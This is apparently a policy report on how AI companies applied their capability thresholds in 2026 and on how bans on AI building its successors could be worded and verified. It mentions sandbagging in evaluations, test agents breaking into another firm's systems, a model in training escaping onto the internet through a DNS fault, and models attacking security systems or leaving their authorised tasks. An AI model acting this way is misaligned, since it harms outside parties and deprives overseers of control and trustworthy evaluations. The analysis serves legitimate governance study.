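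*Beyond Training* still considers compute thresholds useful as a first screen for models that might be highly capable. This seems right, because flagging some harmless models only leads to extra checks. Tests of a model's abilities would measure the danger more directly, but they can only be run once the model, or an early version of it, exists. Barnett notes that if the model then proved too dangerous, its developer could not reliably prove it had deleted every copy.

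## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to limit themselves by testing what their models could do, and pledged in writing to stop work if a model became dangerous before they had adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026. OpenAI announced on 1 September that a model had crossed its highest threshold for cyberattack skills, and began releasing it two days later. The thresholds led to stronger safeguards and some delay, but did not stop either company's work for long.

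### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both set capability thresholds in advance and tie stronger safeguards to each one. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and the company applies them in four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model, using good tools and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests.
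2. They compare the scores with levels they chose beforehand as signs that the model may have crossed a threshold.
3. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results, asks for deeper tests if it wants them, and judges whether the model has crossed.
4. The same group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

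The judgement in step 3 is based partly on the test scores. These scores are only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects this, it has to find a test that gets around the problem or assume a cautiously high level of ability.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

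PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that its first policy, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. The 2025 version kept the promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under that version, Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

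One of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy that set the threshold.

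Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

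The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic concedes that the situation the argument describes had not yet arisen. The company gave up the pledge because it expected the pledge to become too burdensome.

The timing looks suspicious, but AI R&D-4 would not have forced a pause. It required security that Anthropic already had in place, plus a written case for how the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, would have been much more burdensome because it required security that could stop a foreign government from stealing the model. Anthropic now recommends protection against attackers backed by leading states to the industry. For itself, it promises ambitious research projects on security, close monitoring of its AI development, and published risk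 reports. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets that it will grade itself on, and "not hard commitments".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. GovAI, a British research centre, raises the concern in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other developers will weaken their commitments too, but also sees value in a company being honest about what it can't promise. Weaker commitments would matter beyond the companies because, as GovAI notes, the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

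In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, whereas its old policy required it to pause.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's framework has two levels of cyberattack ability:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model, prevent misuse before outside release, and guard against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use |
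| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its High threshold in February 2026. This did not require it to stop anything, and it added safeguards with each later release. In July, agents taking one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards it used for customers would probably have prevented the attack. Those safeguards were not protecting outsiders from OpenAI's own experiments. A test might not count as "large-scale internal use", in which case OpenAI could have followed the text of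 its policy and still had the accident.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and then ran more tests. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts guiding the assessment, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a computer from an ordinary user account. OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September.

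By then OpenAI had slowed down in several ways. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack had halted some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. When the release began on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work.

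OpenAI said these safeguards were sufficient. In tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model. About one in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI has other layers of defence. In another of these tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the previous model targeted the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

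### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

Whether OpenAI broke its duty to halt depends on when Astra crossed the threshold. If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI probably broke it, because it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large run three weeks later. It could reply that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. If the duty began with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI never needed to halt, because its safeguards were ready the same day.

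OpenAI decided both the date of the finding and what would count as a Critical standard, which the 2025 framework did not contain. In September the company said its safeguards had to cover misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model, but it gave no pass mark for either. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the rules on 18 August, and the September announcement applied the old definition without mentioning a new version.

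On a generous reading, OpenAI complied with the wording of its framework, but that wording was so loose that almost any serious set of precautions would have met it.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers, even though it rated this model Critical too, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model had helped to write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the people who maintain Linux, with proposed repairs. Restricted release may well do more good than harm here, since defenders can fix the flaws first. But most readers in 2025 would not have expected "halt further development" to allow such a release.

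### Thresholds for automating AI research

Both companies also have thresholds for AI systems that do AI research, and they have set them in very different places:

| Threshold | Level |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (AI R&D-4) | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| Anthropic, 2025 (AI R&D-5) | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or double the rate of AI progress |
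| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must only improve its security. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, as it must for cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2026 threshold does not require the company to halt development.

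Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which together multiply the effective scale of training by nine. At double that rate, the effective scale would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The company must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

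Anthropic may be close to this line. METR's October estimate put the company's pace at just under double the earlier rate, with a margin of error that reached well above double, and AI had probably contributed much of the increase. The estimate might be too high for this purpose because it is about well-specified tasks, while the policy is about AI capabilities as a whole. On the other hand, it might be too low because METR compared Anthropic with a year earlier, when AI was already helping with the work, while the policy asks for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI.

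Anthropic does not appear to have declared that its models crossed the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, this much uncertainty would have counted against the company, but the new wording applies only if Anthropic itself determines that its models have met the threshold. The other way to meet it, replacing the whole research staff, looks further off, since Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work in August.

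OpenAI's Critical level would allow much more acceleration than Anthropic's threshold, because it requires five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's requires twice the normal pace. OpenAI's "automated research intern" sounds more like its High level, but the announcement about Astra covered only cyberattacks and gave no finding on self-improvement.

### Halts that no threshold required

The longest interruptions of 2026 did not come from a model reaching a set level:

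| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some advanced training | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from September | A model in training got onto the internet |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned date in October | The model did not meet safety standards |
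| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Safeguards were not ready |

In the September incident, a model exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the outside. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, states how long the resulting pause lasted and describes a control OpenAI has since built, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly failed to stay reliably within its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented both the pause and the delayed release as sacrifices made to meet its safety standards.

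Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the company's delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January disappointed him. Smaller research projects continued, which he admitted would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic chose to pause nine months after dropping its duty to do so, while its competitors were free to carry on. This weakens the argument that a unilateral pause is unrealistic, at least for a six-week pause.

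Like the flu researchers of 2012, the companies decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI is trying to make such decisions more systematic. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

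### Who checks the companies

Outsiders gained some access in 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In November OpenAI signed agreements for four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged the same access that employees have, and that the agreements fall short of this. Apollo, for example, will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can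 establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The first assessments concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, which leaves the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold with OpenAI.

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on capability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about eight.

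A perplexity limit would replace some judgement with a number. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement from letting a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Limits on training compute miss that improvement too. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

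### Did the thresholds work, or did they move?

Some evidence favours the thresholds. The prospect of a Critical rating made OpenAI test Astra more thoroughly, move work into more secure environments and restrict who could use it. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the protections it adopted to avoid helping amateurs make biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the texts also let outsiders see exactly what changed.

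It is less clear that the thresholds caused the delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. The two-week pause followed the attack, and OpenAI would probably have paused after its agents broke into another firm even if it had no framework. The September halt, the shelved release and Anthropic's delay also suggest that the companies will stop when they are worried, whether or not a model has reached a written threshold.

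The case that the thresholds moved is strongest for the duty to stop. Anthropic removed this duty before having to act on it, and replaced its entry-level researcher test with a much higher one just as the old test was becoming hard to pass. OpenAI kept the duty but interpreted it so that development could continue. Neither company needed anyone else's permission, whereas even the missile regime, which lets each member judge its own exports, can change its text only if every member agrees.

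Not every revision was self-serving. Anthropic once finished a set of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse, which may be true. A company that learns as it goes will sometimes have good reasons to rewrite its rules, but an outsider who sees only the new text cannot easily tell whether a change is a correction or an excuse.

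The promises that held up best let work continue under stronger protection. A better test of the duty to stop would be a case in which a company found that its model had crossed a written threshold, lacked adequate safeguards, and kept the model on hold while a rival overtook it. GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest case so far, but OpenAI already had another Astra model on the market, and no written threshold required it to hold the new one back.

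## What would a total ban on AI building its successors forbid?

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed them. A total ban would leave less room for judgement only if its text specified how much AI may contribute to AI research. Depending on its wording, a ban could outlaw much of what these companies' researchers now do, or it could allow an AI system to design its own successor as long as a person formally approved the design.

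### Four bans and three cases

Three cases show how much the wording matters:

- **Coding assistant:** a researcher asks an AI model to fix a faulty training script, checks the repair and starts the run.
- **Overnight agents:** researchers plan a set of experiments and go home. Agents write the code, train some small models and report the results in the morning.
- **Sign-off:** an AI system picks a research idea, then designs, trains and tests a new model as capable as itself. Staff approve its work without changing anything.

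| Possible ban | Coding assistant | Overnight agents | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help in AI research | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No training of a successor without human approval | Allowed | Allowed if approving the plan is enough | Allowed |
| No fully automated cycle from idea to trained model | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear, because staff did sign |
| No superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless the new model turns out to be superintelligent |

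Only the ban on all AI help clearly forbids the sign-off case, and it also forbids fixing a script.

### No AI help

A ban on all AI help resembles the zero-yield standard for nuclear tests, which forbids even the smallest self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had already stopped testing when it accepted that standard. Anthropic, by contrast, would have to reorganise most of its engineering to comply with a ban on AI help, because by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged there.

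Drafters would also have to define "help". Developers use models to write training data and to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and a researcher may read an AI summary of a paper without asking for one. Drafters who exempt some of these uses would have to decide where the exemptions stop.

People also disagree about whether a ban should cover today's use of AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers see an early stage of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964, while others see ordinary tools used in work that people still direct. The coding assistant fits the second description. Banning it would give up useful work and, by itself, prevent little danger.

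### Human approval

The best-known text on self-improvement is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. It proposes a red line against any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", or that builds "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

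The Beijing line would forbid the sign-off case because it requires human approval "and assistance", and the staff approved the work but did none of it. The scientists also wrote "should be able to", which covers a system that could improve itself even if it never has. They would require developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the line.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed since September 2025, cites the Beijing scientists and lists among its examples a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the scientists' wording, this doesn't mention human "assistance", so authorization alone might be enough. Someone would also have to decide how much improvement counts as significant. The campaign offers its red lines only as examples and asks governments to agree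 on a set by the end of 2026, with scientists and diplomats working out the definitions.

The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but a rule that lets a person authorise self-improvement permits it in some circumstances. Unless the rule requires an outside reviewer, that person could be one of the developer's own staff.

The criteria for meaningful human approval also "remain unclear", as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper that takes up the Beijing proposal, puts it. Suppose AI agents propose 200 small training runs in one night. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each would need 50 hours, so in practice people would approve an overall plan and leave the details to the agents. That seems reasonable if the plan is specific, but approving a plan that says only "find a better training method"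 would leave almost every decision to the agents.

The Beijing wording might exempt the overnight experiments, because the small models would be much less capable than the agents that trained them. A regulator would then need a capability threshold to decide when a new model is close enough in ability to the agent that trained it to count as "similar".

### The fully automated cycle

A ban could also let AI help build its successors but forbid it to do the whole job. Representative Greg Casar said that the bill he introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders in September 2026 would halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The same month, Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill with criminal penalties to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026)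 reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

A ban on full automation would interrupt little current work, since none of Anthropic's research was fully autonomous in the autumn of 2026, but it might matter soon. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies claimed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research.

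The word "fully" in Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement would weaken a ban based on that definition, because a developer could comply by having a person choose between two research ideas that a machine proposed. Scientific American instead describes the company's idea as models building successors "with little human input".

A token human step would also do little to slow the work. If people keep a share h of a project that used to take them a year, and machines do the rest s times faster, then

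overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

With s set at 20 for illustration:

| Share of the original work that people keep | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 10 times |
| 1% | 17 times |

Real projects would speed up less, because training takes time however clever the researcher is. Still, a law meant to slow AI research would have to set a threshold for how much of the work people must keep. The measured share would depend on what the regulator counted, as Anthropic's figures of 80%, 26% and zero showed.

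### Banning the result

The remaining option is to ban superintelligence without restricting the methods used to develop it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 70,000 people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. By the definitions used here, this is a conditional moratorium, though it could last indefinitely.

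The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That definition is clear enough for a petition, but a developer's lawyer would object to it in a criminal law. A model's abilities are so hard to predict before training that a developer could learn it had broken the law only after doing so. Punishment would then come too late to prevent the dangerous model from being built.

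In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a capability no regulator could test for directly.

A few words could change what the Sanders and Casar bill forbids. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release instead describes AI that "exceeds" human abilities across "most domains". The second description is harder to meet, and a prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already meet the first. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know which description applies.

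The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and a process for reviewing models.

### Banning the steps before it

Drafters can answer the lawyer's objection by forbidding the steps that lead to a dangerous result. Drunk driving laws do this. They apply even if there is no crash, and drivers can know in advance what is forbidden. But to make the offence clear, many countries set a blood alcohol limit, which also covers some drivers just over it who would have got home safely.

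Campaigners can reasonably use a simple phrase and leave such details to the drafters. The 1994 American ban on "assault weapons" had a simple name, but its text listed particular models and features and restricted magazines holding more than ten rounds. Drafters have to choose the precursors well, however. The 1994 law left more powerful hunting rifles legal.

Scher and colleagues' draft takes the same approach. It forbids governments from developing superintelligence or allowing activities that "materially advance" towards it, and it treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without permission has therefore broken the rule even if the model is mediocre. The company can know this before it starts training, but only because the total ban depends on a compute threshold.

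The draft's restrictions on research cover four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power it needs
- ways to train such systems across scattered sites or to evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

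An international office would sort this research into prohibited work and "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research, or help others do it.

These rules apply to the subject of the research and do not depend on who carries it out. That avoids the problem of measuring the human share, but it means that people may not do the prohibited research either. In the three cases, the draft would have these effects:

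- The coding assistant could fix a script for a small run. For a run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would approve the code first, along with a list of small changes that the developer could make during training. A repair outside that list would need new approval, whether a person or a machine wrote it.
- The overnight agents could work on a drug-discovery model. They could not freely look for a much better way to train general-purpose models.
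- The sign-off system could not invent a greatly improved training method. But with the inspectors' permission it could build a new model below the limit from approved techniques, even if it did all the work itself.

The draft would therefore allow a machine to build a successor as long as the successor was not much of an advance.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a loophole for small improvements that add up. Suppose a laboratory finds 12 improvements in a year and each one cuts the necessary computing power by 10%. No single improvement looks dramatic, but together they cut it by 72% (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), slightly more than a year's progress at the commonly cited rate of a factor of three per year. The office would need to set a numerical threshold, or at least a rule for adding up small gains.

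*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the parallel draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this gap by restricting any improvement to the training methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. This comes closer to a total ban, but it could also restrict a minor change that saves a company 1% of its electricity. Scher and colleagues' version restricts less work that is harmless and leaves more to officials' judgement.

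### What an inspector could see

A nuclear explosion happens at one place and time. Automated research may take months and consist mostly of ordinary computer work, so an inspector might have no single event to look for.

A large training run is the nearest equivalent, because it occupies thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. With 2025 methods, training also needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a data centre serve customers but not train models. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) was less confident, saying that algorithmic research and scattered computers are far harder to track than nuclear facilities.

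The overnight experiments would be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues' draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and in a ten-hour night those chips would do only about 6% of the amount of computing that requires approval. The agents could run in a monitored data centre, where their work might look like any other programming unless inspectors read it.

In the coding case, an inspector could examine the script and the record of changes but could not reliably tell from the finished code whether a person or a model wrote it. Records of model use would help if they were complete, but a researcher could ask a model on a private phone and type in the answer.

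In the sign-off case, an inspector would see the training run and the signatures, and would have to find out whether the reviewers had actually evaluated the design. Reviewers who approved 500 designs, rejected none and spent two minutes on each were probably not evaluating them. The inspector could also ask reviewers to explain why the system had chosen its design. But a company that knew about these checks could train its reviewers to pass, or tell them to reject an occasional proposal.

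Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This monitoring depends on the work requiring scarce experts. If AI agents can do most of the work, a secret project needs fewer people, so there are fewer who could report it.

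Under the draft, officials who suspect a hidden site can demand an inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the governing council must agree by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The parallel draft requires only a majority of a 15-member council, so a suspected government could not block the inspection alone.

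## Would states and companies accept either kind of limit on AI?

The United States and China would probably both want the veto over inspections that Scher and colleagues' draft gives them, because the access needed to prove compliance also exposes secrets. Verifying a threshold on training would expose fewer secrets than verifying a ban on AI building its successors, so governments and companies would probably accept a threshold more readily. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talks on AI but not to any limits on it.

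### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring under an arms agreement must be good enough to catch cheating without revealing so much about a country's weaknesses that its rival gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides will not reach a deal.

Inspections can expose a state's weaknesses as well as its violations. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid the country's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. Saddam therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding them. Britain resisted inspection between the world wars because it did not want anyone to see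 how small its stocks of war material were. Khrushchev had a similar fear in 1963.

Negotiators can sometimes narrow the access that inspectors need. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections at home. The INF Treaty relied on more limited visits. At one missile factory, the Americans proposed a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States considered the risk acceptable.

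The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines a common technology may learn about many other things too.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
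|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections were tolerable because an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

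Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom right of the table and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. It mainly concerns military uses that an inspector could recognise only by examining the software, whereas a large training run is easier to find. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI, since others can observe the effects, but they concede that a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done. That would be too late if creating the model were itself the danger.

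### What inspectors would learn about AI research

Daley places training clusters between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, which is hard to separate from ordinary industry. A cluster is large and visible, but customers, spies and soldiers may all use the same chips. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China could keep training AI but would declare every training run above a threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it.

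Even this agreement could reveal a lot of information. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears such leaks provides less data, so doubt about compliance grows and opponents of the agreement can demand more access.

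His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring should reveal only whether a country is complying, and that the inspected country should be able to check what information left the building. The missile sensor worked on this principle. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody knows whether their method would withstand a hostile government.

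Some methods of checking a compute limit would reveal more about a company's work than others. Scher (2025) describes two in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that preceded the draft agreement. If data centres used slow cables that hamper training, inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the models. Alternatively, a company could give inspectors enough information to repeat part of a computation and compare the results, but this would reveal much more about its methods.

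If governments trusted neither method, they could switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they were off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end the income from running existing models.

| Limit | What inspectors must establish | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI chips | The chips are off | How many chips there are, and where |
| Compute threshold | How much computing each training run used | Patterns of chip use, perhaps some training methods |
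| No AI building its successors | Whether people or AI did the research | Research plans, code and records of model use |

How much access inspectors need depends mostly on what stays legal in the same building. A complete shutdown is the easiest limit to check, though it is also the most expensive to obey. A ban on AI-built successors would leave human research and commercial use legal, so inspectors would have to read the research to find a violation. Companies would probably resist that more than a count of computing operations, since their research methods are among their most valuable secrets.

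### Objections to the comparison with weapons

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concludes that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts and warnings from past failures and makes ambitious proposals seem thinkable. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, which favours this conclusion. A successful policy is a good model only if the circumstances are similar enough, although a failed one can serve as a warning without a close match.

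One difference between AI and technologies restricted in the past is the amount of money at stake. Scher compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments restricted in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, and he guesses that the AI industry is around 30 times larger. A limit on new training could still let companies sell access to their existing models. That would only partly address the financial objection, because investors have paid for new data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

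Governments owned their nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most advanced AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that the US government has less control over these companies than it had over its nuclear programme. But governments have accepted inspections of private industry before, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules to protect their trade secrets. AI companies also depend on very few suppliers. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all advanced AI chips, so a government could track new chips without the cooperation of every developer.

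The speed of AI development is a harder problem. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. McNamara notes that governments took about 25 years to negotiate the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring ideas that negotiators later used for the 1996 test ban.

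Governments can sometimes move quickly after long preparation, as when they finished the 1963 treaty in ten days. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make an arms agreement possible. Daley therefore wants laboratories, chip makers and scientists to start testing monitoring methods in short cycles now, before there is a treaty. This would save time on the technical work, but governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

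The most serious objection is that the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting advantage. Coe and Vaynman's model shows why this matters. In a simplified form, a state has no reason to cheat if

[q + d(1 − q)] × S ≥ q × G − k

Here q is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that monitoring catches it before it succeeds, S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. Suppose q is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1, in arbitrary units:

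| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance of detection needed (d) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 110 | 100% |
| More than 110 | No monitoring is enough |

If a government thinks a secret AI project could give it permanent dominance, even excellent monitoring may not deter it. Daley accepts this, and says his proposal would appeal mainly to countries that do not expect a small lead to last. There is some reason to doubt that such a lead would last. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the first atomic bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite extreme secrecy.

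Scher, by contrast, thinks that a superintelligence nobody can control would destroy its makers too, so winning the race would bring no gain. A leader who believed this would not be tempted to try, but Scher concedes that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous. Whether the United States and China could agree on a strict limit may therefore depend more on what their leaders think they would gain by winning than on better inspection methods.

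### What could play the part of stockpile stewardship

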